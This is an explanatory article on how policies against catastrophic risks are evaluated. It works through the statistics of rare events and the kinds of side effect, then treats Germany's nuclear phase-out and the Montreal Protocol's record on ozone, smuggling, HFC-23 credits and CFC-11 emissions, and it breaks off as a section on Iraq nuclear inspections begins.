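# Policies against catastrophic risks in practice: outcomes, side effects and revisions

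## How can a policy be judged when the catastrophe has not happened?

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of the ozone layer. Laws that use the phrase set their own thresholds. Governments adopt policies, alone or by treaty, to make such events less likely or less deadly. Some of these policies have run for decades, such as the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals and the international inspection of nuclear material. Others are only a few years old, such as the American controls on exports of AI chips.

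A fair judgement of such a policy starts with its intended outcome, the change that policymakers said they wanted. It also considers side effects, which are consequences that were not the aim, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Most of these policies have been tightened, narrowed, replaced or repealed at least once, so it should also consider whether the revision reduced the side effects. The intended outcome is usually the hardest part to judge because it is the absence of a catastrophe.

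### Thirty quiet years

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of some catastrophe each year, and it adopts a policy that may halve that chance or may do nothing. The probability of thirty years without the catastrophe is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, if the policy does nothing, and 0.995^30, or about 0.86, if it works, so thirty such years are likely whether or not the policy works.

The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two numbers, called the likelihood ratio, which here is 1.16. An observer who began at even odds that the policy works should end at about 54%. Reaching a ratio of 20, which most people would accept as strong evidence, would take ln 20 / ln(0.995/0.99) years without a catastrophe, or about 595. If the starting risk were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, it would take roughly 6,000 years.

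Even with a perfect policy that removed the risk entirely, thirty years without a catastrophe would be only 1.35 times (1/0.74) as likely as with no policy effect at all. A catastrophe is also only weak evidence that the policy failed. The chance of at least one in thirty years is 26% if the policy does nothing and 14% if it works, so an observer who started at even odds should still put the chance that it works at about 35%.

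All this assumes that somebody knows the starting risk and that it stays constant, and in practice neither is true. A long period without a catastrophe is then even harder to interpret, because it also supports a third possibility, that the risk was always far below 1%.

### What evaluators look at instead

When the catastrophe has not happened, compliance is the easiest thing to measure instead. An evaluator can count licences, inspections and filed reports, usually reliably. But people can fully comply with a rule that addresses the wrong problem, and the counts miss people who intend harm, because they do not file reports.

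Proxy measures are one step closer to the danger. They are observable quantities such as shipments, stockpiles or the number of laboratories that hold a pathogen. Judging a policy this way depends on the link between the proxy and the probability of catastrophe, which is normally an assumption. A proxy can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a recession, and once an agency's reputation depends on a number, its staff have a motive to improve the number even if the risk doesn't fall.

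Tests of the safeguard itself are better evidence, where they exist. A tester tries to get a forbidden item past the check and records how often it gets through. This gives a failure rate only for the routes the tester thought to try, and testers work under time and legal limits that a determined attacker may not face.

Near misses and small accidents provide more data than catastrophes because they are more common. The best-known study using such data on nuclear power is Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of incidents and accidents at nuclear plants. As cited by economists studying the German case, it estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. The method has two weaknesses. More reported incidents may reflect more danger or only more honest reporting, and the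 extrapolation holds only if large accidents follow the pattern of small ones. The "dragon kings" of the title are events too large to fit that pattern.

The standard way to judge an ordinary policy is to compare places or firms under the rule with a comparison group outside it. No such group exists for a catastrophe that would hit everyone. Even for smaller outcomes, the comparison overstates the rule's effect if the restricted activity moves from the covered group to the uncovered one, because this makes the covered group look safer and the uncovered group more dangerous.

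The remaining option is to model the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. Every claim that a policy "worked" relies on a counterfactual, stated or not. If the model is explicit, critics can at least see its assumptions, and the modeler can test it against data not used to build it, though nobody can test it against the history that did not occur. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, for example, Wiener thought it almost certain that thirty years of American risk regulation had done more good than harm, but conceded in a footnote that the claim is difficult to test because thorough data are lacking and a different regulatory history is so hard to model.

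### Kinds of side effect

The modern discussion of side effects starts with the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton listed five reasons why actions have results that nobody planned. The first two are ignorance and error. People may also want the first result so much that they do not consider later ones, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", or their basic values may oblige them to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a prediction can change people's behaviour and so prevent itself from coming true. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results are necessarily bad, and noted that when something changes after a government acts, the change may have other causes.

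Sixty years later, the policy analysts John Graham and Jonathan Wiener collected case studies in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) in which an effort to reduce one danger had created another. They call the risk a policy is meant to lower the "target risk" and the one it raises the "countervailing risk". They classify the results by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four types, which Tumney lists in a review also titled *Risk versus risk*: offset (same kind, same people), transfer (same kind, other people), substitution (another kind, same people) and transformation (another kind, other people).

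That grid suits medicines and pesticides. Rules against catastrophes work on people who can move, hide, give up or hit back, and for them it helps to sort side effects by what those people do:

- Displacement: the restricted activity moves to a place, supplier or method that the rule does not cover, as when traders smuggle AI chips into China.
- Substitution: something else replaces the restricted thing and may carry a risk of its own, as with the refrigerants that took over from ozone-destroying ones and warm the climate.
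- Chilling effect: people give up lawful and useful work because a rule makes it costly or leaves them unsure whether they may do it.
- Perverse incentive: the rule rewards the harm it is meant to reduce. If a laboratory loses its licence for reporting an accident, the rule pays for silence.
- Retaliation: a government that the rule hurts answers with restrictions of its own.
- False reassurance: people drop other precautions because they believe the rule has dealt with the danger.

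False reassurance is the hardest to document, since the evidence for it is usually the catastrophe.

With airbags, the harm can be counted alongside the benefit. Wiener cites figures from the US road-safety agency showing that, by 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat could do better on both, and Wiener calls such a change "risk-superior". When a government narrows a rule and complaints about side effects die down, it may have improved the rule, or it may have reduced the side effects only by giving up some protection. Death counts can show which has happened with airbags, but there are no such counts for a pandemic that has not happened.

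Wiener also explains why regulators let side effects grow. Agencies specialise, so the new risk is often another agency's responsibility. The most vocal groups are not always those who bear that risk, and analysing it takes time and money.

These arguments met opposition, including a direct response to Graham and Wiener in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (Hansen and Tickner, 2008). *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the 1995 book, reported that many American environmentalists saw risk analysis at the heart of the Environmental Protection Agency's work as a brake on protection. The worry is reasonable, because a list of possible side effects is easy to write and useful to anyone who wants no rule at all. Wiener himself granted that some claims about side effects are "no doubt exaggerated". He gave the example of critics of toxic-waste clean-ups who count every worker's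 injury as a harm caused by the policy, when the policy adds only the danger beyond that of the job the worker would otherwise have had.

### Germany's reactors: a priced side effect and an unpriced benefit

Germany's exit from nuclear power shows how lopsided the evidence can be. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut eight of Germany's seventeen reactors almost at once and set 2022 as the end date for the rest. Fear of an accident drove the decision, and the economics of the reactors had not changed. This makes the case unusually good for study, because the closures and later changes in power generation are less likely to share a cause.

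Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. According to Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, they trained an algorithm on data from German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran it with and without the closures and took the difference as the estimated effect. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the increased risk of death from air pollution from fossil-fuel plants.

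An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's working paper of January 2020, used data to 2017 and estimated a higher cost, $12.2 billion a year, along with more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. Because the published cost range is lower, that death toll should not be cited with the later figures. The working paper still shows more clearly how the estimate was made. It put the loss of nuclear output at 53.2 terawatt-hours a year and the rise in hard-coal output at 28.5. It estimated mortality costs in two ways. Reported emissions, combined with other researchers' damage estimates, gave $8.7 billion a year, and readings from pollution monitors near the plants gave $4.3 billion. Lowering the value of a statistical life from $7.9 million to about $3 million cut the first estimate to $3.3 billion. The plants' output was measured, but the deaths were inferred from a model of the electricity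 market and from studies of how pollution affects health, so no individual victim can be identified. Still, the two methods were independent and their results differed by a factor of only about two. Very few policies against catastrophes have independent estimates of their benefits that agree this closely.

To estimate the benefits, the working paper used a figure from the literature that put the combined cost of accident risk and waste at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. At $3 per megawatt-hour, the phase-out saves $0.2 billion a year, and at $30, far above the usual estimates, it saves $2 billion. Jarvis and colleagues then calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the policy to break even. A cost of $12 billion a year comes to about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost was about $750 billion, so the chance of one such accident in Germany over the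 period would have to be about one in three.

With the published costs of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to roughly 10% to 25% at 2017 exchange rates (about $1.13 to the euro). The estimate by Wheatley and colleagues implies a far smaller chance of an accident. Germany had just under 4% of the world's reactors, and if they were as dangerous as the average, their share of the global risk over 21 years comes to a chance of between 0.4% and 1%. For the policy to break even, a government would have to regard a Fukushima-scale accident as ten to sixty times worse than the highest estimate of its cost.

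Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that expected deaths are a poor measure of a global catastrophe, because rational people are risk-averse and will pay more than the average loss to avoid a very large one, as buyers of insurance do. An accident at one reactor is not a global catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies less strongly. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* likewise treats the nuclear phase-out as a matter of risk preferences, and notes that no liability insurance or medical system was ready for a Chernobyl or a Fukushima. Deschenes concedes that the benefits are hard to quantify. But a multiple of sixty implies very strong risk aversion, and coal smoke also kills people who did not choose that risk.

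What would have happened without the phase-out is also disputed. Defenders of the policy argue in the same article that it sped up investment in renewables and so helped to make clean power cheaper around the world. Jarvis and colleagues tested part of this argument in the working paper. Crediting the policy with 30 terawatt-hours a year of extra renewable power lowered their estimate of its annual cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Their model does not include the effect of cheaper solar panels in other countries. Other research does not settle the dispute. *Nuclear phase-out*, a later article on carbon emissions, observes that studies of Germany rely primarily on simulation. The case that the policy's costs exceeded its benefits is strong on expected values, but it depends on an accident probability that no German record could confirm.

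### Rules that come with a review date

If nobody can know in advance how a rule will turn out, policymakers can plan to find out. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) named this practice in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*. Their definition requires a prior commitment to re-examine the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-examination, so a review date alone does not qualify.

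The researchers looked for this practice in American federal regulation and found few examples. Of 32 initiatives that were supposed to revisit old rules, five met the definition. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without first learning anything new. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies of its past rules, but in interviews its own staff could not connect the studies to any change in those rules.

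The best example of planned review is the set of US national air-quality standards. Amendments passed in 1977 require a new scientific review of each standard every five years. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The agency has often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Even so, it has both tightened and loosened standards. The rule on airborne particles shifted from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5, as studies showed that small particles did most of the harm. Congress had funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform those reviews.

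Interest has since spread to newer technologies. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the International Risk Governance Council's report on its 2016 conference, includes sessions on synthetic biology and self-driving cars. But this method is easier to apply to air pollution, which harms people every year in numbers researchers can count. A review of a rule against a rare catastrophe will have plenty of fresh evidence about costs and delays and almost none about disasters prevented. Reviewers who follow the data will therefore tend to loosen such rules, whether or not the rules work. Writing tests of the safeguard into the policy from the start is probably the best way to counter this tendency.

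### Which policies get studied

In each of the following cases, a government adopted a rule, or at least justified it, as protection against a catastrophe, and somebody recorded what happened next. The cases with long records come first. Selecting for recorded outcomes introduces a bias, because researchers study rules whose effects are visible. Germany's power plants produce hourly data, for example, and a firm that loses export sales tells its shareholders and its senator. Researchers have little to write about when a rule works quietly or has no effect.

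Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk*, a 1985 article about safety rules that shift risk around, that no one knows how common such cases are and that many or most safety measures work without any conspicuous shift. The share of well-studied policies with bad side effects is therefore no guide to the share among all policies. Secrecy further biases the record on weapons controls, because evidence that a control stopped something may be classified, while the companies that lost money from it are free to publish their losses. Most of the cases are also American, partly because American agencies, auditors and courts document so much.

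## Did the ozone treaty work, and what did it do about the problems it caused?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, probably has the best-measured record of any policy against a catastrophic risk. Scientists can measure both the chemicals in the air and the ozone overhead, so they don't have to rely on compliance counts to judge the treaty. Several problems arose that the negotiators had not planned for, and the parties (member countries) changed the rules in response, with uneven results.

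Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as coolants, and later as spray propellants, solvents and gases for blowing foam. They are almost inert near the ground, which made them safe to handle and also lets them drift upwards unchanged for decades. In the upper stratosphere, as dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026) explains, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O3) in a cycle:

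Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it bonds with another gas. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the surface, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring, which no model had predicted. Clouds of ice and acid that form in the polar winter convert stable chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which start destroying ozone when sunlight returns.

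### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits how much each country produces and consumes, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Its first schedule was mild. Richer countries had to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption, known as Article 5 parties, got ten more years to comply.

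Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Since the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund has paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes in developing ("Article 5") countries. By December 2025 it had authorised $4.38 billion, according to *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*, a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, though $335 million of this is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

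Treaties are normally hard to change because each government must ratify each change, but the Protocol lets its parties "adjust" the schedules for chemicals it already covers without ratification. They can do this by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the Article 5 countries and the rest. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. The parties used this process to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out. In 1990 they agreed to complete it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it.

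Panels of scientists and engineers report to the parties at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes. McCray and colleagues rarely found this kind of planned adaptation in American regulation.

### What has happened to the ozone layer

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That figure relies on government reports, but measurements of the atmosphere provide an independent check. The last full official assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), found that chlorine and bromine from the long-lived controlled chemicals were still falling in the lower atmosphere. (NOAA is the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere.) In the stratosphere over Antarctica, ozone-depleting substances have fallen since about 2000 by roughly a third relative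 to levels before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a release from the UN's weather agency, WMO.

If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These commonly used dates come from the 2022 assessment. The executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

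The size of the ozone hole, the area where ozone falls below a set threshold, is a noisy measure of the treaty's effect because it varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in over two decades. WMO (2026) put its peak ozone shortfall at 36.7 million tonnes, against a 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. A year later the hole was the largest in a decade. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported a peak of 10.5 million square miles and attributed it to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the winds that seal in cold air around the pole. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals barely changed between the two years. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10% to 20%) larger at the chemical levels of 2000. Comparing two individual years would not reveal that effect.

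Researchers need long records and models to separate the treaty's effect from the weather. Solomon, Ivy and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer*, found that the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and attributed at least half of this to the fall in chlorine and bromine. The record is less clear outside the polar regions, where Ball, Alsing and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a continuous decline in lower stratospheric ozone offsetting ozone layer recovery*, reported that ozone was still declining in the lowest part of the stratosphere. Scientists disagree about how much of that decline is due to natural variation in the winds and how much to a changing climate. The decline does not suggest that the phase-out failed, because ozone has risen in the upper stratosphere, where chlorine from CFCs has its clearest effect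 outside the poles.

### The world without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a NASA model of atmospheric chemistry and climate to simulate a world in which emissions of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, relative to 1980. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed to almost nothing because the air there had become cold enough for the ozone-destroying reactions now confined to the poles. In the simulation, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

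*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) modelled the effect on plants in the same kind of scenario. Ultraviolet light stunts plant growth, so forests and soils take up less carbon. By the end of the century, plants and soils in the model held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, which would warm the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0°C. The CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have added about 1.7°C. The carbon estimate is the less certain of the two, because no experiment has exposed plants to as much ultraviolet light as this scenario involves, and the researchers had to extrapolate.

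Both studies assume that emissions would have grown 3% a year, reaching ten times their 1987 level by 2065, and that people would have kept buying CFCs even when sunburn set in within minutes. But the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. The simulations therefore show what the chemicals could have done, but probably overstate how much of that damage the treaty prevented. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) needed less extrapolation because it stopped at 2013. In its simulation without the treaty, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by that year, and a deep hole formed over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

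### Did it succeed only because substitutes were cheap?

People who doubt that the treaty holds lessons for other risks often say that industry already had cheap substitutes, so governments only had to approve what was about to happen anyway. If that were true, the treaty itself would have contributed little.

The timing suggests that the treaty spurred the development of substitutes. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s and gave up most of the work around 1980. The likely substitutes cost more than CFCs, and with no regulation expected, nobody would have bought them. Spray cans were easy to convert, but in 1987 there were few proven alternatives for refrigerators, car air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and cars, reached the market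 only after governments had agreed on limits. Costs then fell faster than regulators had expected. *Falling Prices* (Hodges, 1997) reports that the American estimate of the cost per kilogram of CFCs eliminated dropped by roughly a third between 1988 and 1993, even though the target had tightened from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out.

Smuggling is the most direct evidence that substitutes were not cheaper than CFCs. People risked prison to import CFCs in the 1990s, and foam makers went back to using them in the 2010s. China and India also waited to join the treaty until richer countries had agreed to pay for conversion.

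Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals was cheap compared with the harm they would have caused. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, cites an official American estimate from the 1980s that put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits at over $3.5 trillion, mostly from skin-cancer deaths avoided. The country would have gained far more than it spent even if it had acted alone. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argue that the cuts of the late 1980s look like what each country would have done in its own interest. Their argument covers only the early years, before the full phase-out and before most developing countries had to make cuts. Where substitutes stayed expensive or awkward to use, the phase-out was slow. American strawberry growers kept using methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting fumigant, for about a decade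 after its official end in 2005, under exemptions that the parties to the treaty renewed every year.

The substitutes became cheap enough largely because the rules created a market for them. The negotiators were helped instead by a benefit so large that big countries wanted to act anyway, and by an industry with few producers.

### Refrigerants that warm the climate

Producers replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy less ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and destroy practically none. But both substitutes warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016, mainly because the older chemicals were being phased out, but also because air conditioning was spreading.

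The switch from CFCs to HFCs substituted one group of greenhouse gases for another, but it did not cancel the treaty's climate benefit. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about an eighth as much as a tonne of CFC-12, the gas it replaced. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders et al., 2007) calculated that by 2010 the ozone treaty would have cut warming emissions by five to six times as much as the first targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But without new limits, yearly HFC emissions were projected to almost triple between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

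In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. The Kigali Amendment requires cuts of 80% to 85% from each country's baseline, with final deadlines ranging from 2036 for richer countries to 2047 for the last developing ones. It extends the ozone treaty to gases that do not harm ozone. Because the treaty did not already cover HFCs, the parties could not impose the cuts through its adjustment procedure. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

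The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their initial targets. These figures come from governments' reports, and gas already inside equipment will keep leaking for years. The amendment's phase-down of HFCs is projected to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The Secretariat estimates that the phase-down alone will avoid a little over 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. Larger estimates include more than the phase-down. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the advocacy institute IGSD, reaches 460 billion tonnes over four decades by adding the energy savings from more efficient cooling machines.

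The treaty may need another revision to deal with some of the newest refrigerants. HFO-1234yf, now the main refrigerant in car air conditioners, warms the climate very little, but it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid. The acid builds up in water, and no natural process removes it quickly. It is disputed whether the expected amounts are harmful.

### The trade in smuggled CFCs

The phase-out of CFCs led to smuggling. Rich countries ended production in the mid-1990s, but developing countries could legally continue until 2010, and Russia missed its deadline. Millions of cars and refrigerators still needed CFC refills. In the United States, a tax that had reached $5.35 a pound by 1995 widened the price gap between legal and smuggled CFCs, and customs officers in Miami came to rank CFCs second only to drugs among smuggled goods. Estimates at the time put the worldwide illegal trade at 20,000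 tonnes a year or more, but nobody could verify them.

Smugglers used gaps in the rules. Countries could still import recycled CFCs, so some traders labelled new CFCs as recycled, and the two are hard to tell apart with a chemical test. Others declared that shipments were in transit to a country where CFCs were legal, then sold them locally.

In 1997 the parties agreed on an amendment that requires every country to license imports and exports of controlled chemicals, whether new, used or recycled. Officials can then compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. The amendment took effect in late 1999. Around the same time, donor governments paid Russia to close its CFC plants, which stopped production by the end of 2000. CFC smuggling declined, but it would have declined anyway as the plants closed and old equipment wore out. No study separates the effect of licensing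 from the effects of those other changes.

The incentive to trade illegally returned whenever a new limit raised prices. After the European Union tightened its HFC quotas in 2018, illegal HFCs entered the EU too. The parties to the treaty discussed better licensing and measures against illegal trade at their November 2026 meeting, but put off a decision for another year.

### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

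HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Factories produce up to about 3 or 4 tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. According to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, HFC-23 has an atmospheric lifetime of 222 years and warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. Factories can burn the gas cheaply, but until the 2000s few factories in developing countries had a reason to.

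The reason was the Kyoto Protocol, not the ozone treaty. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned one credit per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Companies and governments in rich countries bought these credits to meet their own targets. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits at the time. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year, and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, could therefore earn about 3.5 million credits a year, worth €35 million at €10 each. Wara (2007) calculated in *Is the global carbon market working?* that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He expected buyers to pay more than €4 billion for destruction that cost perhaps €100 million.

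Plants could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which gave them a perverse incentive to generate more of the waste or make more HCFC-22. The rule-makers had partly foreseen this, so they admitted only plants that were already running in the early 2000s and capped both the output and the waste rate that could earn credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined the plants' monitoring reports and found that the caps had not removed the problem. Some plants made less HCFC-22, or generated less HFC-23, in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Ordinary changes in operation can also affect the waste rate, so the reports do not prove that any one plant did this deliberately.

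Stronger evidence came from Russia. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas, under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. Every project in the study raised its waste-gas generation to unprecedented levels once more waste could earn more credits. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because each plant is compared with its own earlier output and all of them changed in the same direction. The result applies to the Clean Development Mechanism only by analogy, because that scheme had tighter caps.

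The board of the Clean Development Mechanism suspended its HFC-23 rules in 2010 and in 2011 cut the waste rate eligible for credits from 3% to 1%. The European Union, the largest buyer, barred these credits from its carbon market from 2013. This ended the reward for making waste along with the payment for burning it, so factories that had earned millions from their incinerators now had only the running costs. China subsidised destruction for some years, and India ordered its producers to pay for it themselves in 2016. The Kigali Amendment required destruction under the treaty, though only "to the extent practicable".

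### CFC-11 from plants that did not officially exist

Production of CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing foam, should have ended everywhere by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, so some emissions were expected, but they should have fallen each year.

Air samples show total emissions, including those nobody reports. Natural processes destroy about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so if the amount falls by less than that, emissions must make up the difference. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, based on NOAA's measurements at remote sites. Changes in the winds can cause part of such a slowdown, but the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern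 hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new northern source. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Other pollution that reached Hawaii with the CFC-11 suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined readings from two stations closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan, with models of the wind. It found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes, and that the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but it is hard to trace because few stations are downwind of the world's industrial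 regions.

The measurements showed where the gas was coming from, but not who made it or why. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency published interviews in which Chinese foam companies admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, an HCFC whose supply the treaty was by then restricting. In its *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* (2019), the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also judged that new production for foam was the most likely cause of the emissions. China stepped up inspections and reported closing some illegal plants, but their known output was far too small to account for the emissions.

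Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 26% in one year, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level, and attributed some 60% of the global fall to it. Publicity and enforcement are the obvious explanation, since the drop followed the 2018 paper so closely, but no one has published an account of which plants closed. Some of the illegal CFC-11 remains in insulation and will leak for decades.

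### The gap that remains

HFC-23 now poses the same problem, still unresolved and with a larger effect on the climate. China and India had reported destroying nearly all of their HFC-23 by 2017, but *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) found that global emissions reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Emissions rose further in 2019. The gap between measured and reported emissions appeared after 2014 and peaked at about 15,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *Countries Discuss the HFC-23 Blind Spot and More at 36th Montreal Protocol* (2024), by the American environmental group NRDC.

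*A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park et al., 2023) traced about 47% of the global mismatch in 2015–2019 to eastern China, where emissions grew from about 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019. Possible causes include idle incinerators and unreported factories, but air measurements alone cannot distinguish between them.

The treaty adds to the problem by exempting chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. It restricts HCFC-22 as a refrigerant but not as a feedstock. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163%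 between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, these emissions would delay the recovery of the ozone layer in the mid-latitudes by about seven years. The parties have not limited feedstock use, and factories have to burn more HFC-23 as they make more HCFC-22 for plastics.

The latest figures show little change in the HFC-23 gap. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes for 2023, compared with 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes for 2022. Known sources other than HCFC-22 production do not explain the gap. The 2023 gap has roughly the same warming effect as 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's experts presented an update in November 2026 that still showed a discrepancy. The parties responded by encouraging countries to voluntarily share emissions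 estimates based on air measurements and by asking the scientists for another report. They could not agree on the terms for new monitoring stations in the regions that have none.

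## What did nuclear inspections miss in Iraq, and how were they changed?

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors audited what governments declared. They had no check comparable to the air samples that revealed unreported CFC-11 production. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme on the same site as the reactors that inspectors visited.

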